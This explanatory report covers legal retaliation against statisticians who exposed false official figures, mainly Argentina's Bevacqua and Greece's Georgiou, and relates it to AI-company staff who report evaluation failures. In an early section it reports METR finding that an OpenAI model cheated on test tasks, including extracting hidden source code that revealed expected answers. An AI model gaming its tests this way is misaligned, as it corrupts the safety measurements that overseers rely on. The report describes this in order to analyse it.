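# Legal retaliation against technical staff who expose misleading official data, and what it predicts for staff who report AI evaluation failures

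## What legal retaliation is, and how cases can be compared

In 2007 Argentina's government dismissed Graciela Bevacqua, the mathematician who directed the country's consumer price index. In 2011, while she was publishing her own price index, the government fined her and brought criminal charges against her.

Governments and employers in many countries have taken legal action against people who published correct figures, disputed official ones or reported unsafe systems. Some of these people are whistleblowers in the usual sense of insiders who report wrongdoing, but whistleblower laws tend not to cover the many who aren't. The same question of legal protection now arises for researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities, because companies publish the results and file them with regulators.

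In this report, official data are figures or test results that a government presents as authoritative, or that a company presents as authoritative to a government or the public. Examples are an inflation rate and a crash-test result that a carmaker files with a regulator. Technical staff are the statisticians, analysts, engineers and researchers who produce or check such data. A disclosure means telling someone, such as a manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist, that data are wrong or a system is unsafe.

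A channel is the route a disclosure takes, together with the legal protection attached to that route. The European Union's general law on whistleblowers, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), separates internal reporting within an organisation, external reporting to a competent authority, and public disclosure. It protects someone who goes public only if they first reported to an authority and no appropriate action followed in time, or if they had reasonable grounds to fear that the public was in imminent danger, that they would face retaliation, or that a report would not be acted on. The same true statement can therefore be protected in a letter to a regulator but not in a newspaper. A protected disclosure is one whose content, recipient and discloser are all covered by a law that forbids retaliation.

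Legal retaliation is the use of law against a person because of a disclosure, through prosecution, a civil suit, a fine, a threat of suit, or dismissal on a stated legal ground. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more. It names fifteen forms of retaliation, including withheld training, bad references, blacklisting and psychiatric referral. These can do as much harm as a lawsuit, but they leave few records. A prosecution or fine usually has a date, a statute and a ruling, which makes it possible to compare the case of a statistician in Buenos Aires with that of an engineer in California.

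### Three acts that look alike

Different law applies to publishing a correct figure as part of one's job, publishing a rival figure, and reporting or leaking someone else's wrong figure, though people often group the three together.

Someone who publishes a figure as part of their job has permission to publish it, so an opponent has to attack the way they did the job or remove them. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) describes the dismissal of Erika McEntarfer, head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, on August 1, 2025. The bureau had issued large revisions to its job estimates, and the administration said she had done this to embarrass the president. The commissioner has no role in producing those estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. The association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021) recounts how Greek prosecutors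 won a conviction against the country's chief statistician, Andreas Georgiou, for failing to put the 2009 deficit figures to a vote of his agency's board. Employees who refuse an order to falsify a figure belong in the same group, because they are insisting on doing their job properly.

A rival figure comes from someone outside the official system who has collected their own data. They haven't breached confidentiality, so a government that wants to stop them has to use something other than confidentiality law. Argentina used a consumer-protection law on misleading advertising.

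Reporting or leaking someone else's wrong figure usually means using information that belongs to the employer, which raises issues of confidentiality clauses, trade secrets and official secrecy. Whistleblower laws are written for this kind of disclosure. The directive protects people who pass on information about breaches of law that they came across through work. A consultant who publishes her own inflation estimate or a chief statistician who releases the deficit on schedule has not reported a breach. Staff at an AI company will mostly be reporting someone else's figure, though a researcher who signs the company's safety report is also publishing a figure as part of the job.

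### The forms retaliation takes

- Criminal charge: Argentina charged Bevacqua in 2011, and a judge ruled in her favour in 2015.
- Civil suit: a Greek appeals court held Georgiou liable for slander over a public statement defending his agency's figures, which the EU's statistical office had validated, according to the International Statistical Institute (ISI).
- Regulatory fine: Argentina's trade authority fined private consultancies 500,000 pesos each, about $125,000 at the time and the most the statute allowed.
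- Threat letter: the Argentine government wrote to consultancies and to Bevacqua, and one letter, which GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* quotes, told a firm that the law prohibits publicity "that contains inexactitudes".
- Dismissal on another stated ground: in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, while the researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety, as Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported.

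Dismissal on another ground is the hardest form to classify, because someone has to decide whether the stated ground is a pretext that hides the real reason. Employers sometimes have unrelated reasons to fire someone who has made a disclosure. OpenAI said its firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and the public accounts are not enough to tell whether that is true.

The outcome of a case therefore depends heavily on who has to prove what. Under the contributing-factor standard, an employee need only show that the disclosure played some part in the employer's action. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, adopts this standard. Once the employee has met it, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

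### Six facts for every case

Cases are easier to compare when each record covers the same six facts: what the person disclosed, to whom, whether later evidence confirmed the data, which legal instrument the other side used, what protected the person, and the outcome and how many years it took. Bevacqua's case needs two entries because she did two different things.

| | Dismissal, 2007 | Fines and charges, 2011 |
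| --- | --- | --- |
| What she disclosed | By her account, she refused orders to manipulate the price index | Her own price index |
| To whom | The officials giving the orders | The public |
| Did later evidence confirm it? | Yes, in a 2024 criminal verdict, then still open to appeal | The same verdict concerned 2006–07 data; the IMF also criticised the official figures |
| Legal instrument | Removal from her post | Fines under a fair-trade statute; criminal charges |
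| What protected her | Nothing at the time; later, a change of government | The courts |
| Outcome | Reappointed in December 2015, removed again two months later | One fine revoked in 2013, cleared of the criminal charges in 2015, one fine then still open |

Most of the legal outcomes come from Amstat News' *Argentine Mathematician Cleared on Charges of Publishing Alternative Price Indexes* (2015), and LatinNews reported her return and second removal. The row on confirmation is the least certain. MercoPress (2024) reported that a court had found Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary who pursued her, guilty of rigging data that the statistics institute published in 2006 and 2007. Moreno replied that the sentence rested on other charges and that the data were accurate. Even if the verdict stands, it came seventeen years after her dismissal, too late to help her.

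Whether the data were right often has little bearing on the legal result. Moreno's office said the private estimates lacked "scientific rigour", according to Index on Censorship, but the consultancies won on grounds unrelated to accuracy. Marval, a law firm that represented one of the fined bodies, explains in *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari Review of Rulings That Revoked Fines* (2013) that the appeals court found the statute inapplicable because it governs advertising to consumers, and a report on average prices is not advertising. One Supreme Court judge added that the accuracy of the estimates was, as a rule, irrelevant under that section.

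Under whistleblower laws, protection also does not depend on whether the information was accurate. The European Union requires only that the person had reasonable grounds to believe it was true when they reported it, so someone who made an honest mistake can be protected, while someone who reported a correct figure without such grounds may not be.

### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, used to inform a decision on its release or a report on its risks. To test ability, testers typically give the model a set of tasks, score its attempts and compare the result with a threshold. The company has usually described that threshold in advance, along with the safeguards it will add if a model crosses it. In tests of behaviour, testers look for things like deception or cheating.

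The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly, this is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement,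 based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

The choice of scoring rule changed that answer by a factor of more than twenty. Price indexes also involve choices of method, but the profession has had a long time to debate them, whereas *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". An employee who says an AI result is wrong may be exposing a falsehood or taking one side in a dispute about method, and a manager or judge could easily mistake one for the other.

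Developers run many of these tests themselves. Government institutes run some, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a network of these institutes formed in November 2024. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run others under contract. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information.

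Access has since widened somewhat. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would work on the company's premises, under protocols that cover discussions with employees and publication. One of them, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" that CEO Sam Altman had promised.

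Evaluation results inform the company's decision to release a model and go into published safety reports, often called system cards, and filings with regulators. California's SB 53 makes parts of this compulsory for frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. By the time they release a new model, frontier developers with revenue over $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

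### Four test situations

An evaluation failure is an AI evaluation that was invalid, skipped, suppressed or misreported. Four situations cover most of what an employee might come across, and they differ in how clearly anyone has broken a rule.

In situation A, a company publishes a result it knows is wrong. For example, a safety report might give a low score for biological-weapons knowledge even though the team knows that a broken script marked correct answers as failures. This situation is the closest match to publishing a rigged inflation rate. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

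In Situation B, a safety report or filing omits a result, but everything it includes is true. The employee's position is weaker here because the law requires summaries, which always leave things out. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, though they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The employee would have to argue that the omission made the summary misleading, or that the missing result came from an assessment the company had to report.

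In situation C, the company went ahead with a release after a test that was invalid or that it had cut short, possibly without anyone lying. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was also unreliable, but METR said so publicly, which leaves an employee little to expose. The case is harder when a company treats such a measurement as reassuring and doesn't disclose the problem. If its published safety framework promised a valid test, the release may breach that framework, which is itself a violation in California. Without a definite promise, the employee has a serious concern but perhaps no breach to report.

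In situation D, an employee gives an unpublished result to an outside evaluator rather than to a manager, a public authority or the press. The company may have invited the evaluator into the building, which makes it unclear whether the employee has leaked anything. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. According to Chan, Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

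### What each kind of evidence can show

Individual cases show how retaliation works, including which statute a prosecutor used, who came to the person's defence and how many years it took, but not how often it happens. Statutes and rulings show what a person could claim in court, but give little idea of how hard it would be to claim. The law favoured the Argentine consultancies from the start, and the litigation still ran for about two years. Counted outcomes, such as the share of complaints that succeed, give rates only for people who filed something. Surveys can reach people who stayed silent, but they rely on those people's own accounts. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as whether the promise of anonymity makes people more willing to report, but the participants rarely have a career at stake. The record of AI companies is the most directly relevant to AI staff, but it is short and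 the parties dispute much of it.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) recorded 58 items about each of 30 randomly chosen cases, but they chose from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample is random only among famous cases. They state that it includes only people whose reports succeeded. Only 13% had reported anonymously, which they attribute to the sampling, perhaps because a named person makes a better news story.

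Some cases are deliberately kept off such lists through non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which a person promises not to criticise a company, often in exchange for money or shares. An engineer who objected to a test, lost their job and signed one would probably not appear in any collection of cases, so researchers can only guess how many such people there are.

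## The prosecution of Greece's chief statistician

Greek courts dealt with parts of Andreas Georgiou's case for about fifteen years, and the European Court of Human Rights also ruled on it, so the public record is long. Georgiou, an economist, worked for many years at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) before he became head of the Greek statistics authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he sent the European Union a higher figure for Greece's 2009 deficit. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011, and in 2025 he was still trying to overturn a conviction.

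### How the deficit figure changed

A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it collects. EU countries report the deficit as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces that year. A deficit of 15.4% means the government spent €15.40 more than it collected for every €100 the economy produced. EU rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP.

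To calculate a deficit, statisticians first have to decide which bodies count as government. Under EU accounting rules, a state-owned railway's losses stay out of the deficit if it earns enough from fares to count as a business, but add to the deficit if it depends mainly on the state. Statisticians also have to decide when to record bills that the state has run up but not yet paid. These choices give a government plenty of ways to make its finances look better than they are.

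Twice a year, national statistics offices send their deficit figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat checks them and can publish them with a "reservation", a formal statement that it doubts their quality. It had done so with Greece's figures several times. In spring 2009 the official estimate of that year's deficit was 3.7% of GDP, and in October a newly elected government put it at 12.5%. Eurostat published 13.6% in April 2010, with a reservation, and said unresolved questions could push the figure higher. In November, after Georgiou's staff reworked the accounts, ELSTAT reported 15.4%, and Eurostat published it without a reservation. Part of the increase came from moving loss-making state companies into the government's accounts.

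Most of the bad news was therefore out before Georgiou took the job. His revision added 1.8 percentage points, worth about €4 billion.

### The accusation

The claim that Georgiou had inflated the deficit came from within ELSTAT. Zoi Georganta, an academic and former member of its board, said he had worked with Eurostat to misrepresent the figures to ease the way for Greece's bailout, according to the news site Greek Reporter. The version that went to the courts was that he had caused €171 billion of damage, according to The Economist's *Significant figure*. That is roughly three-quarters of Greece's 2009 GDP and about forty times the size of the revision.

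It was reasonable to be suspicious of a new figure, because Greece's figures had been wrong so often. The IMF was also one of Greece's lenders, and Georgiou's accusers said that he had kept his IMF job for a few months after taking over at ELSTAT. If so, he had at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. The rules on which companies count as part of government also require judgement, so an honest economist could have disputed some of the revision.

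Greece agreed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office and six months before he published the revision, so his figure can't have forced the country to ask for help. A weaker version of the accusation, that the higher deficit led to harsher austerity later, fits the dates. But it would hold only if the figure were false, and Eurostat had validated it. The ISI pointed out that the Greek government kept using the revised figures during the years of prosecution.

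Miranda Xafa, a former member of the IMF's executive board and a supporter of Georgiou, argues in an opinion piece, *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025), that the accusation also suited politicians. She writes that the centre-right New Democracy and the radical-left SYRIZA both wanted voters to believe that the lenders' conditions had caused the crisis, when the crisis had led to the conditions. In December 2014 Alexis Tsipras, the SYRIZA leader and soon to be prime minister, asked in a speech "why did ELSTAT really inflate the fiscal deficit". Governments led by both parties declined to defend Georgiou, saying they do not comment on cases before the courts.

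### Three sets of proceedings

Georgiou faced a felony charge, a lesser charge of breach of duty, and slander cases. They overlapped for years, and news reports sometimes confuse them.

| | Felony charge | Breach of duty | Slander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What he disclosed | The revised 2009 deficit and debt | The revised figures for 2006–09, without a board vote | A statement defending the revised figures |
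| To whom | Eurostat and the public | Eurostat | The public |
| Did later evidence confirm it? | Yes: Eurostat validated the figures and Greek governments kept using them | Yes, on the same evidence | Yes, as far as the figures go |
| Legal instrument | Criminal charge of complicity against the state | Criminal charge | Criminal case and civil suit by a former colleague |
| What protected him | Appeals judges who refused to order a trial | The European Court of Human Rights and an EU code on statistics | Greece's Supreme Court |
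| Outcome | Third and last dismissal in 2019, more than seven years after the investigation began | Conviction in 2017, annulment reported in 2026 | Supreme Court annulments; civil plaintiff gave up by May 2024 |

The American Statistical Association's 2019 account also refers to other criminal investigations, none of which appears to have led to a trial.

### The felony charge

Two of Georgiou's colleagues at ELSTAT faced the felony charge with him. In Greece, a council of appeals judges had to decide whether the evidence in a felony case of this kind justified a trial. The felony case never reached trial, although newspapers usually call the council's decisions acquittals.

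Investigating judges and prosecutors who had examined the charges in detail proposed dropping them on two occasions, but their superiors refused. The council first cleared the three in 2015. A criminal section of the Supreme Court reversed that decision and sent the case back. In 2017 the council cleared them again, this time on the recommendation of the appeals prosecutor and with only one member voting for a trial. In May 2018 the Supreme Court annulled the second decision at the request of its own prosecutor, Xeni Dimitriou. Greek Reporter noted that the file by then included a Eurostat document confirming that the data Georgiou had submitted met the EU's requirements.

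Stelios Kostarelos, the prosecutor who handled the case at the appeals court, said that Georgiou should stand trial for falsely attesting to a higher deficit. The third council disagreed, ruling on February 28, 2019 that the charges could not be supported, Greek Reporter reported. The American Statistical Association warned at the time that Supreme Court prosecutors might step in a third time. They didn't, and the felony case ended.

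Each annulment sent the case back to be reconsidered, without establishing that the deficit figure was wrong. That was enough to keep three statisticians facing a felony charge for years.

### The breach-of-duty conviction

Prosecutors filed the lesser charges in 2013. Several investigating judges and prosecutors had proposed dropping this case too, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* (2023). The complaint came from two political appointees to ELSTAT's board, who accused Georgiou of keeping his IMF job, failing to convene the board as the law required, and sending the revised figures to Eurostat without the board's approval.

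In December 2016 a three-judge court rejected all the breach-of-duty charges against Georgiou after a five-hour hearing, according to Greek Reporter's *Former ELSTAT Chief Georgiou Acquitted for Criminal Breach of Duty* (2016). That acquittal did not last either, and an appeals court tried him again in the summer of 2017. Xafa calls this double jeopardy, but many European legal systems let prosecutors appeal an acquittal, so a second trial was not irregular in itself.

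On August 1, 2017, the appeals court convicted Andreas Georgiou on one count, failing to obtain board approval, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. It cleared him of two other counts that his lawyer considered more serious. The lawyer compared the result to facing charges over a fatal crash and being "convicted for failing to renew your driver's license", according to an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News. A European Commission spokeswoman would not comment on the ruling but said the Commission had "full confidence" in ELSTAT's data from 2010 onwards.

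Georgiou appealed to the Supreme Court, whose own prosecutor asked the judges to annul the conviction. The judges upheld it (Hope, 2018, *Greek supreme court rejects statistics chief's appeal*, Financial Times), which made the conviction final in Greece.

### How a court could convict him while the figures stood

The count Georgiou lost concerned who had the authority to send the deficit figure to Eurostat, not whether the deficit was 15.4% or 13.6%. If the law required the board's approval, he broke it even though his figure was correct, and he would have complied with it by sending a wrong figure that the board had approved.

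His defence rested on the European Statistics Code of Practice, a set of principles for the EU's statistical offices. Its indicator 1.4 gives the heads of those offices "the sole responsibility" for deciding on methods and on "the content and timing of statistical releases". Georgiou read this literally to mean that the head of the office decides what to publish and when, so asking a board to vote on a deficit figure would itself have breached the Code. Xafa adds that the rule exists to keep politics out of official statistics, and that political interference had been Greece's problem all along.

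The prosecution needed a narrower reading, in which the clause protects a statistics office from ministers but leaves in place any internal rules set by national law. Greek law had given ELSTAT a board. At the 2017 trial, the prosecutor argued that Georgiou should have consulted his fellow board members about the revised deficit and objected to one man holding so much authority, according to Protothema's *Prosecutor says Greece’s former statistics boss is guilty* (2017).

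That argument has some merit. ELSTAT was new, the figure affected the whole country, and its head had just arrived from one of the lenders. Public bodies often use boards so that no official can make a big decision alone. An official who thought his agency's statute conflicted with a European principle might also have sought a legal ruling first.

But people described the missing step differently. The newspaper Naftemporiki's *Supreme court rejects motion to quash conviction of former stats authority chief* (2018) described it as officially briefing the other board members, the prosecutor spoke of consulting them, and the American Statistical Association's accounts refer to a vote. Briefing colleagues takes little effort and might catch an error, whereas a binding vote gives the board a veto over the number. If a majority had rejected 15.4%, Georgiou would have had to withhold the figure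 he believed was right or ignore the vote. Two of the people voting would have been the appointees who later filed the complaint.

The Code's wording favours Georgiou's reading, since "sole responsibility" for the content of a release is hard to reconcile with a binding vote by someone else. In 2015 the EU put nearly the same rule into a binding regulation, which suggests that its lawmakers meant the rule seriously, although the regulation could not settle what Greek law required in 2010. In any case, this was a question of EU law, and Georgiou had asked the Greek judges to refer it to the EU's court, which settles such questions.

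### Georgiou v. Greece

A national court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what a piece of EU law means. A court whose decisions can't be appealed generally has to ask if the answer is unclear and the case depends on it. Georgiou wanted the Greek courts to ask what indicator 1.4 meant. They didn't, and according to Xafa they refused his request implicitly, without ruling on it.

He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In March 2023 its judges held unanimously that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial by failing to deal with his request. They did not decide which reading of the Code was right or whether he was guilty, and they did not rule on freedom of expression, which the court has addressed in the cases of other people who spoke out. But they called for the case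 to be reopened in Greece, which gave him a way back into the courts that had closed it in 2018.

The Greek government challenged the judgment but withdrew its challenge in July 2023, Amstat News reported. Georgiou applied to reopen the case later that year. The Supreme Court scheduled his request for May 2024 and eventually granted it. In August 2025 the ISI welcomed the decision, and the American Statistical Association wrote an open letter urging the court to uphold the independence of statisticians when it heard the case on September 19.

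At that hearing the deputy prosecutor accepted that the court that convicted Georgiou had misinterpreted the Code. According to Xafa, he saw no grounds for a new trial and proposed that the judges annul the conviction and end the prosecution. A Supreme Court prosecutor had now asked twice, in 2018 and 2025, for the conviction to be overturned.

On September 14, 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled the conviction. The same day, *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026), on the Greek financial site Bankingnews, described the ruling as an acquittal that ended his prosecution. Its summary matches the Italian one almost word for word, so the two are probably not independent. The prosecutor had proposed this ruling a year earlier, which makes the report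 easier to believe.

### The slander cases

In separate cases, a former colleague accused Georgiou of slander. The colleague had directed ELSTAT's national accounts division from 2006 to 2010 and was responsible for the deficit and debt statistics that Eurostat could not validate, according to *ASA, International Community Continue to Decry Georgiou Persecution* in Amstat News. The cases concerned a public statement in which Georgiou, as head of ELSTAT, defended the figures produced under his leadership. This involved commenting on the earlier figures, which the colleague said had damaged his reputation.

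The charge was "simple slander". In Greek law, this offence does not require the speaker to know that the statement is false, whereas the more serious offence of slanderous defamation does. A statistician can therefore be prosecuted for a statement that he had good reason to believe.

A criminal court convicted Georgiou, and he lost his first appeal, but the Supreme Court then annulled the conviction. The civil suit lasted longer. A lower court ruled against him in August 2017, the same month as his conviction for breach of duty, and a civil appeals court upheld that ruling in January 2021. In a statement reproduced in the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021), the association's president, Robert Santos, responded that Greece had made Georgiou a scapegoat for austerity.

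In May 2023 the Supreme Court annulled the civil ruling as well, though either side could still ask the appeals court to rehear the case. An opinion piece from May 2024, *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues*, reported that the plaintiff had dropped his suit. It also described a threat to confiscate Georgiou's property. With the suit dropped, the felony charge dismissed and the last conviction annulled, no proceeding against him appears to be open at the end of 2026.

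### What protected him, and what it cost

Eurostat's validation protected the deficit figures much better than it protected Georgiou. It gave the appeals judges a solid reason to dismiss the felony charge, and it probably explains why no court ever found that the deficit was false. It did not help him against the charge about the board or in the slander cases, because those did not depend on the size of the deficit.

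The Code of Practice was the right defence to the breach-of-duty charge, but it failed in 2017 and 2018. Greek prosecutors accepted Georgiou's reading of the Code in full only after the European Court of Human Rights gave its judgment. That court normally takes a case only after the national courts have finished with it, so he had to lose his final appeal in Greece before he could go there. He then waited almost five years for the judgment, and more than three years after that for the annulment.

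Support from other statisticians was unusually strong. Forty-six organisations and more than 1,100 individuals signed a statement in his defence, and colleagues raised money for his legal costs (American Statistical Association, 2018). In 2018 eighty former chief statisticians condemned the prosecution in a statement published by the International Association for Official Statistics, *80 Former Chief Statisticians Condemn Prosecution of Andreas Georgiou*. The US State Department mentioned him in its human rights reports four years running, under denial of a fair public trial, according to *March Brings Welcome News for Andreas Georgiou* in Amstat News. All of this kept the case in the news, but it is hard to say whether it influenced any judge. The Supreme Court made the conviction final within weeks of the largest protests.

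A change of government got Graciela Bevacqua her job back in Argentina for a while, but it did little for Georgiou. Greece had several governments during his case, and blaming him suited more than one party. Whistleblower laws would not have helped him either, because he had only been doing his job.

The sentence was suspended, so he did not go to prison. He left ELSTAT in 2015, while the felony and breach-of-duty cases were both open, and had a final criminal conviction on his record from 2018 until 2026. He also faced years of legal bills. In an interview with The Amherst Student, which Amstat News quoted in January 2023, he said his legal troubles were "always a little bit tiring to the heart to think about".

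## Statisticians and analysts punished in other countries

Greek prosecutors could charge Georgiou with breaking the rules of his office because he held it. Governments elsewhere that wanted to silence people who had left the official system, had never belonged to it or had leaked from it had to use other laws. Argentina used a statute on misleading advertising, Turkey's statistics institute sued over harm to its reputation, Denmark prosecuted under its secrecy law, and Tanzania's parliament created a new offence. The law used determines what a judge must decide, and in most of these cases that did not include whether the figures were right.

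### Commercial law: Argentina

Argentine prices rose 12.3% in 2005, and the government wanted a lower number. In February 2006 the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, tried to get the individual price records behind the index, which confidentiality law protects. *Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that the government then asked staff at INDEC, the national statistics institute, for the names of the shops where they collected prices. It also asked them to make automatic substitutions that would give less weight to products whose prices were rising fast, and to use government-controlled prices for goods that the shops did not have for sale. Each request could pass for a technical adjustment, but the last would have put prices in the index that shoppers could not get.

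The government suspended Graciela Bevacqua in January 2007, then dismissed her in February and gave her job to Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri. The monthly inflation rate immediately fell to 0.4%, and the annual rate dropped below 10%. In July the government fired Cynthia Pok, who ran the national household survey. In January 2008 it cut the wages of INDEC employees, and in May government supporters assaulted some of them at the finance ministry.

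Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, measured how far Argentina's official index had diverged from actual prices, using data that the government could not alter. His software recorded prices on the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries every day from October 2007 to March 2011. He built a price index for each country and compared it with the official index for the same goods (food, drink and household products). In Chile, his index rose 3.00% a year and the official one 3.19%. In Venezuela, the rates were 27.43% and 29.38%. In Argentina, they were 20.14% and 8.38%.

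One supermarket chain might not represent a whole country, so Cavallo repeated the comparison with an online shop for richer customers, then with price-controlled goods only, and then with the short list of foods that INDEC used to define extreme poverty. The gap remained each time. The official series moved in step with his own but at about a third of the rate, so he suspected that someone was changing the final total rather than the individual prices. With his prices, 6.69% of Argentines were in extreme poverty in early 2011, compared with the official 2.5%.

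Private economists were publishing similar estimates, and a think tank led by Bevacqua produced one series using INDEC's old method. For 2012, the consultancies estimated inflation at 25.6%, while INDEC reported 10.8%, according to La Nación's *Para el Indec, los precios crecieron 10,8% durante 2012* (2013).

#### The fines

In early 2011 the trade authority under Moreno began demanding that the consultancies hand over their methods. It then accused them of misleading consumers, treating published inflation estimates as a kind of advertising. Notife's *Procesan a Moreno por sus abusos en defensa de la inflación oficial* reports that Moreno targeted twelve firms and argued that their figures had reduced sales of certain products. That complaint came from a traders' group at Buenos Aires's central produce market, where he had great influence.

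The firms had little chance to defend themselves before the authority. Marval, O’Farrell & Mairal, lawyers for the think tank FIEL, one of the fined bodies, write in *Federal Court of Appeals Quashes Fines on Consultancies for Private Inflation Estimates* (2013) that the authority admitted no evidence except reports on the consultancies' methods by INDEC, the institute whose numbers were in dispute. GlobalCapital reported that firms faced a fine whether or not they responded. One consultant who responded was fined for "improper methodology", again on the basis of an INDEC analysis.

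In May 2013, four of the appeals court's five panels overturned seven fines, including Bevacqua's. In six of the rulings, the judges held that the advertising law did not cover price reports. In the seventh, they found that the authority had fined a firm for withholding information that the file showed it had supplied. Because these grounds were enough to overturn the fines, the judges did not consider whether they violated free speech or due process. The rulings therefore did not establish a right to publish a rival inflation rate.

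#### The criminal case

*Politics and Statistics Collide in Argentina* (Seltzer and Kadane, 2012) reports that Bevacqua and the economist Nicolás Salvatore also faced criminal charges, each carrying two to six years in prison. In September 2012 a judge dismissed the case because the allegations did not amount to a crime. A judge ruled for Bevacqua again in 2015, and an appeal against that ruling was still open in February 2016, according to Amstat News' *Argentine Statistics Making Turnaround* (2016). By then neither of her fines still stood, and the government that had pursued her was out of office.

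#### An average that nobody could be fined for

In May 2011, opposition members of Congress got around the fines by collecting private firms' estimates and announcing the average themselves. Cavallo and colleagues explain that the legislators were immune from prosecution. MercoPress' *Argentina Congress inflation index for August 1.87 double the official rate* (2011) describes one such announcement, at which deputies from several parties presented a monthly rate of 1.87%, based on estimates from about half a dozen consultancies.

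The arrangement left publication to deputies, whom the government could not punish, rather than to the people who measured prices. However, an average hides the method and quality of each estimate in it, and the arrangement did nothing for firms already fined or charged. But the deputies were still releasing the figure at the start of 2013, nearly two years after the first fines.

#### Whether the punishment worked

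If Moreno wanted Argentines to believe the official inflation rate, he failed. Household expectations of inflation followed the unofficial figures from 2007 onwards. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues surveyed about 3,200 people and told randomly chosen groups that inflation was 10%, 20% or 30%, citing either an official or a private source. People reacted to an official 10% roughly as they did to a private 20%, which means they had learned the size of the distortion and were correcting for it rather than ignoring the official numbers.

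The threats silenced some of the people producing data. Cavallo wrote that most independent economists had complied, and that seven provinces had announced they would stop publishing their own price indexes. He could keep his own series going partly because he collected the prices from abroad.

#### The case against Moreno

The consultancies' victory gave Judge Claudio Bonadio grounds to indict Moreno, the official who had fined them, for abuse of authority in 2013. Jorge Todesca, whose firm Finsoport was among those punished, had filed a complaint in 2011. Bonadio found that Moreno had imposed the fines to discipline the firms. He noted that their estimates were close to those of several provinces, which he took as a sign of sound technique. The justice minister objected that Moreno had only been doing his job and that the indictment had come a month before an election.

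The conviction came in a separate case about the index itself. Prosecutors devoted part of their closing argument to the harassment of Bevacqua and a colleague, Clyde Charré de Trabucchi, according to Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Indice del alegato fiscal Causa 5197 Manipulacion de datos del Indec* (2024). The trial court gave Moreno a suspended three-year prison sentence and a six-year ban from public office. In May 2025 the country's highest criminal appeals court upheld the sentence by a majority, leaving the Supreme Court as the only remaining appeal, Cholila Online (2025) reported. The ruling also covered Paglieri, and two other defendants went free.

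Moreno's reply that the verdict did not address the figures themselves has some basis, because he was convicted of abuse of authority and destroying public records, and neither offence requires a false inflation rate. But the courts also held that his actions had led to the total discredit of official statistics, according to La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos*. He has since lost two Supreme Court cases unrelated to INDEC, one over threats at a newsprint company's shareholder meeting and the other over misuse of public funds.

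Bevacqua returned to INDEC in December 2015 and found, she said, a price index "that had been completely dismantled". Her new boss was Todesca, whose firm Moreno had also fined. They fell out within weeks because she wanted eight months to rebuild the index and he wanted it sooner. In February 2016 part of the new opposition revived the Congress average, and she lost her post. El Cronista's *Todesca anunció un IPC para el segundo trimestre* quotes her, in Spanish, conceding that she had not met "the expectations of political timing". Her removal seems to have come from a dispute about speed between two people who both wanted an accurate index, and it shows how little her earlier vindication protected her.

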